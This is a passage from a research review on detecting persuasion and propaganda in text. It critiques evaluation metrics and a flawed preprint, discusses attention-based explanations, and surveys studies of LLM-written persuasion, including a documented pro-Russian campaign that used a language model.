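| Zero-shot | 0.263 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.111 |
| Hitachi | 0.180 | 0.161 | 0.093 | 0.092 |

On Indian news, ReCoT beats the other prompting methods under both rules. Its lead over RePrompting under the shared-words rule is 0.038, less than the 0.044 by which ReCoT's score varies with the number of examples in the prompt. Choosing the loop's examples at random gave a slightly higher best score, 0.378, so the preference for improved reasoning may not matter.

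On the older corpus, ReCoT does worse than a single ordinary example. Its best result there, 0.200 with a different model, is below GEPA's 0.233. Afroz and colleagues suggest that the corpus covers so many subjects that a random example is often unrelated to the article. Another of their results weakens this explanation. Examples refined on Indian news scored 0.185 to 0.224 on the older corpus, better than the corpus's own examples at every prompt size, although articles about Indian farmers are hardly closer in subject to American politics.

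### One model, two scores

The fine-tuned Mistral scores 0.412 on Indian news under a rule based on the longest common subsequence and 0.210 under an overlap rule. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that two phrases share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The first rule scores each marked phrase by its best match with any gold phrase for the technique. The overlap rule counts only characters that lie inside a gold span in the article.

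Suppose annotators marked "the government is betraying the farmers" and the detector marked "the minister met the farmers" in another paragraph. Both phrases contain "the", "the" and "farmers" in that order. Under the shared-words rule, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/6 and F1 is 0.55. Under the overlap rule, all three scores are 0 because the detector marked a different part of the article.

The change of rule also reverses the ranking. Afroz and colleagues call the fine-tuned model an upper bound and report that ReCoT reaches 88% of it. Under the overlap rule, ReCoT scores 32% higher than the fine-tuned model, and several simpler methods also beat it by smaller margins. The fine-tuned model may often produce phrases that resemble the gold phrases but come from the wrong place in the text. The overlap score is the better guide for a tool that highlights words in an article, because readers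 see each highlight in a specific place.

### Four kinds of error

Afroz and colleagues illustrate four kinds of error in a detector's marks but don't count how often each occurs. Under the shared-words rule, ReCoT's precision on Indian news was 0.35 and its recall was 0.46, which suggests that marking too much is a bigger problem than marking too little.

In the first error, the model marked too long a span. Annotators had marked a claim that an organisation was misleading people by saying a policy "is against minorities". The model also marked the next clause, in which the speaker asked for proof. The annotators' span has 11 words and the model's has 20, so word-level recall is 1 and precision is 0.55.

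The model can also mark too little text. The annotators marked a 19-word sentence accusing an organisation of targeting a community through a policy in two named districts, but the model marked only "targeting a particular community". Its precision is perfect and its recall is 0.21. Whether this counts as an error depends partly on the annotators' instructions. Those four words contain the accusation, and annotators told to mark as little text as possible, as in the 2019 corpus, might have chosen them too.

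The third is a false alarm on a strong but factual word. The model marked a statement that some people's actions were "unlawful" and "not legally correct", but the annotators had marked nothing there. "Unlawful" is an accusation in a campaign speech, but in a report on a legal dispute it may just describe someone's position.

The last error is missed ridicule. A speaker called a promise of citizenship "just a lollipop and a show-off", and the model marked nothing. "Lollipop" is harmless on its own, and the insult comes from comparing a political promise to a child's sweet. A detector that relies on emotionally charged words will miss this. Human reviewers will also find this the hardest of the four errors to catch, because nothing in the sentence is highlighted.

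## Highlighting words by attention and sentiment: a preprint that reports 86% accuracy

Detectors trained on well-documented corpora have scored below 60% F1 at marking spans. *Automated Token-Level Detection of Persuasive and Misleading Words in Text* (Nijodo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 scores of 86.5% for persuasive words, 79.1% for misleading words and 90.6% for neutral ones. These would be extraordinary results, especially for misleading words, which people often can't identify without checking facts. But the preprint omits most of the information needed to interpret these scores, and some of its figures contradict each other.

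### The method as described

The corpus began as 5,000 political speeches, marketing campaigns, editorials and social media posts from public datasets, which the preprint does not name. Removing duplicates left 4,800. Software put the words in lower case, reduced them to their dictionary forms, and deleted stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and numbers deemed irrelevant.

A fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, then processed the remaining tokens. The system labelled each token as persuasive, misleading or neutral based on its sentiment (how positive or negative it is), its surprisal (how unexpected it is), the attention it received and its influence on the model's output. The preprint gives no formula for combining these scores and no threshold for assigning a label.

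Deleting stop words can destroy the meaning a detector is supposed to judge. Many stop-word lists include "will" and "not", so "The tax will not help the poor" could become "tax help poor". Small words also help some models process the words around them. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced the prepositions before a word with line breaks. One small model, OPT-1.3B, then gave the correct word a probability 0.09 lower on average. Replacing other words usually did less harm. Two other models did not clearly show this effect.

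### Why the scores cannot be used

The preprint reports an F1 of 86.5%, which requires gold labels, but it doesn't explain where those labels came from. It mentions no annotators, guidelines or agreement figure. If software produced the gold labels from sentiment scores, a high F1 would only mean that the detector had reproduced the software's rule. The preprint also mentions no held-out test set. The corpus and the test set both have 4,800 texts, so the model may have trained on the texts it was tested on.

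The accuracy figures are impossible under the usual definitions. Accuracy for one label could mean recall, but the accuracy and recall columns differ. It could also mean the share of all tokens that the detector correctly marks as having or not having that label. Under that definition, for every 1,000 persuasive tokens, a recall of 84.9% means 151 misses, and a precision of 88.3% means about 112 false alarms. Because accuracy is 85.7%, these 263 errors must be 14.3% of all tokens. That makes about 1,840 tokens in total, so 54% of tokens must be persuasive.

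| Label | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 85.7% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 86.5% | 54% |
| Misleading | 79.6% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 50% |
| Neutral | 90.1% | 89.8% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 52% |

The shares add up to 156%. Counting some words as both persuasive and misleading would not fully explain the excess, because the persuasive and neutral shares alone add up to 106%, and a word cannot be both persuasive and neutral.

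The figures would fit three separate tests in which about half the tokens had the label in question, but the preprint describes no such tests. Precision measured in balanced tests would also fall sharply on ordinary text. If 500 of 10,000 words were misleading, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would find 390 of them and wrongly mark about 1,800 others, which would reduce its precision from 80% to 18%.

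The preprint's conclusions about language don't match its own results. Nijodo and colleagues report that misleading words tend to have negative sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the averages in their chart are all positive: 0.45 for political discourse, 0.37 for social media and 0.28 for media publications. They also conclude that rarer words get more attention from the model, although in their results words of medium frequency get the most.

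The preprint also reports that words with very positive sentiment are usually persuasive. This is circular, because the system uses sentiment to decide which words are persuasive.

The average "persuasiveness score" also rises with word length, from 42.3% for tokens of one or two characters to 88.9% for those of nine or more. The preprint presents this as evidence that complex words persuade. But the score comes from the model, so the pattern may only reflect how the model scores words. Some short words, such as "evil" and "thug", are more loaded than long words such as "municipality".

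### What attention, attribution and surprisal measure

Highlighting words by attention is a common method, so it deserves a separate assessment. GPT-3 and BERT are both transformers, models that update their numbers for each token by mixing in numbers from other tokens. Attention weights are the proportions in that mix:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

Suppose a model is updating "raised" and gives "corrupt" a score of 2, "regime" 1 and "tax" 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A model calculates many such sets of weights. GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, calculates 12 sets in each of its 12 layers, so someone has to choose among 144 sets or average them.

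The preprint's formula for a token's "final attention score" adds up lists of numbers, so it produces another list, which cannot rank words. The formula also describes the information a token receives from other tokens, whereas a measure of importance would need to show how much information the others receive from it. OpenAI's online service for GPT-3 did not return attention weights, and the preprint doesn't explain how the researchers obtained them.

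Attribution scores estimate how much a word affects a model's output. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes the word and runs the model again. If deleting "corrupt" lowers the probability of "propaganda" from 0.90 to 0.60, the word's score is 0.30. This method can miss important words when several have the same effect. If either "corrupt" or "shamelessly" is enough for the model to label the text propaganda, deleting just one changes little. Gradient methods instead calculate how quickly the output would change if the numbers that represent the word changed slightly.

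Surprisal depends on the probability that a model gives a word after reading the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. An unusual surname has high surprisal even when it is correct, while a familiar insult may have very little. Deleting stop words also makes ordinary text less predictable, which can raise surprisal for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

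### Does attention explain a model's decision?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that a word's attention weight usually does not show how much the word influenced the prediction. They studied classifiers that combined an LSTM with a single attention layer, and compared how attention weights and attribution scores ranked the words. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention had a tau of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores.

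Agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. This makes sense because an LSTM's numbers for one word also contain information about its neighbours, so a large weight on "waste" may reflect other words in the sentence.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights after training. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the model gave a 1% probability that the review was positive. With new weights that emphasised "was", the probability was still 1%. They therefore warned against using attention to highlight the words "responsible for" a model's prediction.

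Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so swapping in new weights afterwards reveals little about the original ones. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only possible one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the learned weights were meaningful by giving them to a simpler classifier that processed each word in isolation. Its F1 on film reviews was 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.863 when all words had equal weight. It was 0.700 with weights from a model trained to give similar verdicts with different attention. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the finding that attention correlates only weakly with attribution scores.

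Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found some support for both sides. Removing the item with the highest weight often affected the verdict more than removing one with a lower weight. But in many cases it had little effect, and they often had to remove so many items to change the verdict that the ranking was not a useful explanation.

More recent experiments on language models also give little support to plain attention. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting methods on cases where they knew which text the model had used. For example, they gave a model a passage that wrongly placed a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. If the model answered "Ankara", it had used the passage, so a good method should highlight that passage. Across five models, plain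 attention and a popular gradient method did poorly in most settings. The best method used only the attention heads (individual sets of weights) that mattered most for using the passage, but its accuracy also fell as passages grew longer.

Dangal and Shakya directly increased four small models' attention to common function words by 16% to 24%, which had no clear overall benefit. They confirmed the increase only over short distances, so the result is less certain for longer ones.

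The evidence suggests that average attention is a poor guide to a model's decision, though carefully selected heads can be useful. Even a perfect explanation of that decision shows only which words influenced the model, and the decision may be wrong. To test whether the highlighted words are persuasive, researchers still have to compare them with words that people have marked.

### The Persuasion Index

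A tool can also count surface cues openly. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, describe one that uses published word lists and rules, so a user can trace each score to the features behind it. It has 55 detailed measures, grouped into 15 dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of what it counts |
|---|---|
| Evidence | numbers, citations, named people and organisations |
| Logic and cohesion | "because", "however", repeated content words |
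| Argumentation | "should", "in conclusion", "for example" |
| Specificity | dates, concrete words, "you" |
| Opponent's view | "I see your point", especially before "however" |
| Authority and credibility | titles, institutions, "studies show" |
| Politeness | "please", "thank you", "would you" |
| Commitment | "I have already" |
| Style | text length, rare words, exclamation marks |
| Sentiment | emotional words, such as "devastating" |
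| Impact | "benefit", "cost", "future generations" |
| Engagement | "we", "you", "imagine" |
| Reciprocity | "return the favor", "compromise" |
| Scarcity and urgency | "urgent", "only" |
| Propaganda | "corrupt", "traitor", "everyone" |

Some measures record only whether a cue is present. For the others, the score is 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens. One match in a 50-token text gives an r of 2 and a score of 0.63. A dimension's score is the average of its measures.

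These scores apply to whole texts and don't show whether a claim is true. The lists are also crude. For example, "according to" counts towards evidence, authority and propaganda, but a user can see this and change the lists.

Gong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the 55 measures, using 80% of the examples in each of four datasets and testing on the other 20%. For the two debate datasets, it predicted whether the first of two arguments was better. For Reddit, it predicted whether a reply had changed the original poster's view. For the Anthropic dataset, it predicted whether an argument had raised a reader's agreement by more than one point.

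The next table compares the classifier with two trivial programs, one that always gives the more common answer and one that always answers "yes". Their scores follow from the share of "yes" answers, which we can calculate in the same way as for the preprint. For each dataset, the results for the Persuasion Index and for GPT-4o imply the same share, so the published figures are consistent here.

| Dataset | Share of "yes" | Accuracy | Accuracy, more common answer | F1 | F1, always "yes" |
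|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web debates | 48% | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| IBM debates | 49% | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Reddit replies | 52% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic arguments | 33% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The measures are clearly useful for the web debates and slightly useful for the IBM debates and Reddit. On the Anthropic data, the classifier is less accurate than a program that always outputs "no". GPT-4o has a higher F1 there, 0.49, but only because it labels almost every argument persuasive.

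The Persuasion Index has a separate 86% result, from a test in which a person compared pairs of texts without seeing their scores. Each pair had one text that scored high on a dimension and one that scored low, and the person chose the high-scoring text as the stronger example of that dimension in 249 of 289 pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Because the pairs deliberately contrasted high and low scores, the result provides little evidence about texts with similar scores.

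Gong and colleagues also split each word list in half and scored the web debates with each half separately. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.10 for the list of loaded words, insults and threats, and about zero for the list covering straw men, whataboutism and similar techniques. The propaganda scores for individual texts are therefore unreliable, possibly because short arguments contain too few words from these lists.

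### What a reported accuracy needs

The preprint leaves out most of the facts below. It does make clear that it scores tokens and what its software deleted, and it gives the precision and recall for each label, though not the counts. To judge a word-level accuracy figure, a reader needs to know:

- which texts the researchers used, and what share of the words had each label
- who made the gold labels, what guidelines they followed and how well they agreed before discussing their answers
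- which texts the researchers kept out of training, and whether the training data included other parts of the same articles
- whether the score counts tokens or spans, how it treats partial overlap and what the software deleted beforehand
- which version of the model they used, and what prompt or rule turned its output into labels
- the precision and recall for each label, with the counts behind them
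- how well a trivial program and a single human annotator score on the same texts under the same rule

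## Detecting persuasion written by language models

Most detectors were trained on human writing. A language model may write differently, and its instructions can make its persuasion more blatant or more restrained. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences make persuasion harder to detect in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* Their dataset, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 persuasive texts written by language models in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

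### How the test works

Each text in Persuaficial is a model's version of a persuasive text by a person. The English originals are news passages, posts on X by diplomats and authorities, and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In the other languages, all the originals are news passages. Four models from 2025 or earlier (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) each wrote four versions of every original:

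- a paraphrase, which keeps the persuasion as strong as before
- a subtle rewrite, which makes the persuasion less noticeable
- an intensified rewrite, which makes it stronger
- an open-ended text, which the model writes freely from a neutral one-sentence summary

The same four models then acted as zero-shot detectors. For each English source, they classified 500 persuasive texts and 500 non-persuasive texts by people, answering "yes" if a passage contained persuasion and "no" if it didn't, with instructions to answer "no" when unsure. They didn't have to mark any words, so the scores apply to whole passages.

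The definition of persuasion was broad enough to include much honest argument. It covered loaded wording and attacks on someone's reputation, but also giving reasons for a claim and urging people to act.

If a subtle rewrite removed the persuasion altogether, "no" would be the right answer. To check for this and other faults, two annotators examined 400 of the English texts. Both accepted 88.2% of them as persuasive, faithful to the source and of the intended kind. Most of the failures were small factual changes, and without the factual criterion the figure was 97.7%, which leaves about nine failures. If subtle rewrites made up a quarter of the sample, over 90% of them would still be persuasive even if they accounted for all nine failures. However, the annotators could compare the texts with the originals, so they knew what to look for.

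### Subtle rewrites are the hardest to detect

The table shows F1 on the English texts. For the models' texts, each figure is an average over the four models that wrote them.

| Source | Detector | Human | Paraphrase | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.740 | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.815 | 0.896 |
| News | Llama 3.3 | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.458 | 0.811 | 0.874 |
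| News | Gemma 3 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.645 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| News | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.652 | 0.795 | 0.812 |
| Diplomats | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.496 | 0.810 | 0.867 |
| Diplomats | Llama 3.3 | 0.747 | 0.736 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.829 |
| Diplomats | Gemma 3 | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.635 | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| Diplomats | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.764 | 0.768 |
| Reddit | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.491 | 0.674 | 0.715 |
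| Reddit | Llama 3.3 | 0.652 | 0.649 | 0.554 | 0.669 | 0.683 |
| Reddit | Gemma 3 | 0.664 | 0.671 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.684 |
| Reddit | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.629 | 0.674 | 0.677 |

Paraphrases were about as easy to detect as the human originals, with F1 only 0.7% lower on average. Compared with the originals, average F1 was 5% higher for intensified rewrites, 10% higher for open-ended texts and 20% lower for subtle rewrites. The drop for subtle rewrites varied widely. It was 46% for GPT-4.1 Mini on news, from 0.74 to 0.40, but only 5% for Gemma on Reddit arguments. The pattern was the same in the other five languages, where subtle rewriting lowered F1 by 9% to 43%.

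The detectors had no clear advantage on text from their own model. On news, for example, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.38 on its own subtle rewrites and 0.44 on Llama's.

### A detector that always answers "yes"

These scores look respectable until we compare them with the score of a program that calls every text persuasive. F1 can also be written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

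With 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts, the program has 500 hits, 500 false alarms and no misses:

F1 = 1,000 / (1,000 + 500 + 0) = 0.667

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier that can't tell the texts apart gets its highest expected F1 by answering "yes" every time. Tossing a coin would give an F1 of about 0.5.

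On the human Reddit arguments, the four detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.67, so none did meaningfully better than the program that always answers "yes", which scores 0.667. They scored about the same on paraphrased Reddit arguments, and three of the four stayed below 0.69 even on the open-ended ones. All twelve scores for subtle rewrites are below 0.667, while all the scores for human, paraphrased, intensified and open-ended news and diplomatic posts are above it. The German sample had 580 persuasive texts and 420 others, which raises the "always yes" score to 0.73. GPT-4.1 Mini scored slightly lower, 0.72, on the human German texts.

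A score below 0.667 doesn't prove that a detector has no skill, because a cautious detector can be right whenever it says "yes" and still miss most of the persuasive texts. To separate skill from caution, we need to know how often each detector said "yes" to each kind of text. Modzelewski and colleagues used the same 500 non-persuasive texts throughout, so we can work this out from the F1 scores. Let r be the share of persuasive texts that a detector calls persuasive, and f the share of non-persuasive texts that it calls persuasive. With equal numbers of both,

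F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 on open-ended news was 0.8969 for three of the four models that wrote the texts, and almost the same for the other. Identical scores on different texts suggest that it caught every one, so r = 1. Then

f = 2/0.8969 − 2 = 0.23

If it missed a few, f would be slightly lower. Once f is known, we can find r for any other column:

r = F1 × (1 + f) / (2 − F1)

The next table gives the resulting estimates of how often two of the detectors answered "yes".

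| Source | Detector | Non-persuasive human | Persuasive human | Subtle | Intensified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% | 85% |
| News | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% | 97% |
| Diplomats | GPT-4.1 Mini | 31% | 80% | 43% | 89% |
| Diplomats | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 97% | 80% | 99% |
| Reddit | GPT-4.1 Mini | 80% | 81% | 58% | 91% |
| Reddit | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 98% | 90% | 99% |

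On news, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged subtle rewrites only slightly more often than non-persuasive texts. Gemini could still tell them apart to some extent, but it also flagged nearly half of the non-persuasive texts. Gemini's higher F1 on subtle rewrites therefore comes partly from flagging more texts overall. A prompt that set a lower bar for flagging might have raised GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 in the same way, with more false alarms.

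The Reddit results probably reflect the labels more than the detectors' ability. Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Argues Differently* that ChangeMyView marks comments that changed someone's view, and that researchers often use these marks as a sign of persuasiveness. If the "non-persuasive" texts are comments that failed to change a view, most of them are still attempts to persuade, and a detector with a broad definition of persuasion should classify them as persuasive.

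### What the models' wording means for a word-level detector

Modzelewski and colleagues also compared the wording of the English texts with that of the human originals. They used StyloMetrix, a program that measures 196 features of a text, such as its share of adjectives. For each model and each kind of version they had 1,500 pairs, and they reported the size of each difference as Cohen's d:

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

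A d of 0.5 means that the average change is half the standard deviation of the changes across pairs.

When GPT-4.1 Mini intensified a text, it used more superlative adverbs such as "best" (d = 0.50), more comparative adverbs such as "faster" (0.49) and more adjectives such as "terrible" (0.52). Gemini's intensified rewrites changed in the same direction. Gemma's also had more superlative adverbs (0.44), but its ordinary paraphrases showed nearly the same increase (0.39), so the increase seems to come partly from how Gemma rewrites text in general.

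In its subtle rewrites, GPT-4.1 Mini used "might" (0.45) and plain statements (0.47) more often than people did. It less often used questions or exclamations or addressed the reader as "you". Gemma's rewrites differed in the same ways. Llama's did too, except that "might" was not among its twenty largest differences. The published figures for Gemini's subtle rewrites are identical to Gemma's, which is probably a copying error.

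A detector that relies on charged words can mark "worst" and "disaster" in a campaigner's sentence such as "This tax is the worst disaster our families have ever faced". It would have almost nothing to mark in "The tax might leave some families worse off", which still argues against the tax. Such a detector should therefore have higher recall on intensified text than on subtle text.

The effect on precision is less obvious. A detector trained to mark superlatives will also mark factual phrases such as "the worst drought since 1976". Training it to mark "might" would cause even more false alarms, because careful writers use the word often. The softened sentence about the tax also makes a weaker claim than the original, so a reader has less reason to want a warning.

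None of this directly tests word-level detection. Nobody checked whether adding "might" to a passage made a detector miss it, and the rewrites also changed many other features. A model that answers "no" about a passage might still pick out a loaded phrase if asked for one. The Arabic experiments showed that models can do well at marking phrases and badly at the yes/no question. Researchers could test this by having people mark the persuasive phrases in each original and its rewrites, then scoring detectors on both.

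The extra "might" also doesn't appear in all persuasion by models. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models trying to persuade people hedged less than human persuaders and used more words like "absolutely" and "definitely".

### Propaganda on request

Open-ended texts were the easiest to detect. Modzelewski and colleagues suggest this is because models overdo the obvious signs of persuasion when they write freely. These texts had more commands than the human originals, with an effect size (d) of 0.60 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 1.25 for Gemma.

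In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) identified which propaganda techniques language models use. They reduced 1,000 news articles to one-sentence claims and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3 to write a propaganda article and a neutral article about each claim. A classifier judged 99% of GPT-4o's and Mistral's propaganda articles to be propaganda, and 77% of Llama's. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the request.

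Jose and colleagues counted propaganda techniques using six classifiers, one for each technique, trained on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. They first tried to detect the specific phrases, but F1 was only 0.30. F1 rose to 0.82 when they classified whole sentences instead, at least partly because the classifier no longer had to find the right words. The counts therefore show how many sentences use a technique, but don't identify the words involved.

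Compared with propaganda articles by people, the models' articles differed as follows:

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | more | more | more |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | more | more | more |
| Flag-waving | 3 times as much | more | more |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as much | no clear difference | twice as much |
| Name calling | about the same | a third as much | about half as much |

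The prompt called for an extreme, one-sided article in an urgent tone, which explains some of the loaded language and fear. The low rate of name calling in Llama's and Mistral's articles is more informative, because it suggests that these models tend to use dramatic language rather than personal insults. A detector that mainly looks for insults would flag less in their propaganda than in a person's.

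Some of the counts may also be too high. The classifiers flagged words such as "our state" even in a message of sympathy after an earthquake, and they flagged a factual report about the risk of another one. They also flagged "languishing" in a sentence about sugar prices and "useless" in a report of what fans had called a goalkeeper. When annotators counted techniques in 200 of Llama's articles, their counts agreed well with the classifier's for loaded language (weighted kappa of 0.70 to 0.75) but less well for flag-waving (0.40 to 0.49). The classifier for doubt agreed so poorly with the annotators that Jose and colleagues left it out of their comparisons.

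### Training a model to write less propaganda

An instruction not to write propaganda had almost no effect on GPT-4o. When the user then asked for propaganda, the classifier still judged 99% of the articles to be propaganda. Jose and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same claim, one neutral and one propagandistic. They compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the neutral articles and ignores the others.
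- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both articles in a pair and makes the neutral one more probable relative to the propaganda.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both at once. The model learns to imitate the neutral article, and a penalty in the same calculation makes the propaganda less likely.

They then asked each version of the model for propaganda about 250 new claims.

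| Model | Articles judged propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 77% | 24.1 |
| After DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| After SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| After ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

After ORPO, the model's "propaganda" used fewer techniques than the original model's neutral articles, which averaged 2.6 techniques each. Two annotators read 50 of the new articles without seeing the classifier's labels. One judged 49 of them to be non-propaganda, and the other judged all 50 to be.

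The training clearly removed the visible techniques, but it may not stop a model from slanting an article in other ways, such as by leaving out one side's best argument. The technique counts can't measure this kind of slant because the classifiers detect only techniques within a single sentence. The annotators could have noticed a slanted selection of facts, but they had only the article to judge from.

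### Polite arguments on Reddit

Models argue quite differently when they are not asked for propaganda. Dönmez and colleagues compared how people and three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) replied to 13,498 political and social posts from ChangeMyView. The researchers told the models only that they had one chance to change the poster's view.

The models' replies were more positive and more openly respectful than people's. They used more words that dictionaries associate with trust and anticipation, such as "opportunities", and expressed less negative emotion. They also gave more developed justifications, but asked fewer questions and referred less often to other people in the discussion. In one example, a model answers a post about discrimination against atheists with "I understand where you're coming from" and a general account of the problem, while a person describes the rules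 for getting a liquor licence in Arkansas.

Most propaganda techniques with many labelled examples are hostile or alarming, such as name calling and appeal to fear. A detector trained on them would probably find little in a courteous reply, even one written to change someone's mind. That may be the right result, since politeness and good reasons are not manipulation. But a low count of marked words doesn't show whether a reply was written to persuade. *CLEAR* (2025) does report some measurable differences, though: when models were asked to improve existing arguments, the revised versions were shorter, used longer words and scored higher on persuasion.

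The quality scores in Dönmez and colleagues' comparison come from trained classifiers, and the language models are from 2023. The results therefore don't show that readers found the replies better, or that current models still write this way.

Dönmez and colleagues' finding that the models' replies had less varied vocabulary than people's also conflicts with Persuaficial, where Modzelewski and colleagues found the opposite. Text length may explain the difference. Variety here is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls as a text grows longer and repeats words like "the". The paraphrases in Persuaficial were about as long as their originals, whereas the models on Reddit could write replies of any length up to a limit. In one printed pair, the person's reply has a ratio of 0.81, while GPT-3.5's much longer reply has a ratio of 0.49.

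### Recognising the author instead of the persuasion

The differences in style let a classifier recognise a model's text without judging whether it persuades. A simple classifier by Dönmez and colleagues distinguished the models' Reddit replies from people's with 98% to 99% accuracy. A version trained and tested on another collection of texts, with different models and prompts, averaged 81%. Modzelewski and colleagues trained similar classifiers on GPT-4.1 Mini's texts and reached about 75% for paraphrases, 86% for subtle rewrites and 97% for open-ended texts.

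Subtle rewriting therefore leaves AI authorship easier to detect than persuasion. A monitoring system could use signs of AI authorship to select texts for closer reading. But people also use language models to translate, tidy or shorten honest writing, so AI authorship alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

### Comparing a text with its source

Researchers can ask which of two texts is more persuasive instead of whether a single text is persuasive. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, did this with 2,697 pairs, each consisting of a short text and a version that GPT-4, Llama 3 or Mixtral had made more or less persuasive. Three crowdworkers chose the text with more persuasive language and said whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's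 alpha, was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing between two texts seems easier than finding the exact words, although this alpha can't be compared directly with the gamma values for marking spans.

Pauli and colleagues then trained a model to predict the crowdworkers' average answer on a scale from −3 to 3. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real answers, compared with 0.39 for a prediction from text length alone. The researchers used the model to score paraphrases by five language models that had no instructions about persuasion. All five tended to make persuasive texts less persuasive. Crowdworkers who judged a sample of Llama 3's paraphrases also found the originals more persuasive, by 1.13 points on average.

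This differs from the paraphrases in Persuaficial, which stayed about as detectable as the originals because those models were instructed to preserve the persuasion. A model's assigned role also affects how persuasive its paraphrases are. Llama 3 tended to make texts more persuasive when it was assigned the role of a tabloid journalist, even though it was only asked to paraphrase, but not when it was assigned the role of a journalist for a scientific magazine. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, found that the persuasive language in models' messages also changes with the recipient's gender, in line with common stereotypes.

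Comparing a text with its source would suit a news service that has a model summarise or rewrite articles. The service has both versions, so it could check whether the model added loaded words. Comparison doesn't help a reader who finds an article online and has nothing to compare it with.

### A real campaign

Published propaganda can show what propagandists ask models to write, whereas laboratory texts only show what models can write on request. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in a pro-Russian influence campaign called Storm-1516. Fifty of the sites had published fragments that revealed a model's involvement, such as comments on its instructions. One article included a ten-point checklist. The operators had told the model to rewrite an existing article, condemn the French and Ukrainian presidents, praise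 Putin and avoid mentioning other media.

These operators wanted an obvious slant, so their articles are closer to Persuaficial's intensified rewrites than to its subtle ones. One article blamed the French government for worsening an economic crisis by neglecting thefts of expensive bicycles. Icard and colleagues compared the campaign's articles with 2,385 articles from the mainstream French press, using a program that counts vague and subjective words from a list. The campaign's articles were vaguer, more subjective and more negative.

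The campaign and the press differed modestly in subjective wording, with average scores of 0.54 and 0.48. They differed much more in quotations, which appeared in about 11% of the campaign's sentences and 32% of the press's. This may be because the operators had told the model to remove references to other media. A word-level detector cannot flag missing sources or other omissions, because it can only mark words that are in the text.

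The comparison also can't separate the effects of propaganda from those of machine writing, because the campaign's articles are propaganda that a model very likely wrote, while people wrote the press articles. Neutral articles by the same models would help to distinguish them. Investigators can study only the campaigns they discover, and an operator who asked for restrained articles and removed the leaked instructions would be less likely to be discovered.

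## Marking invented facts in a model's answer

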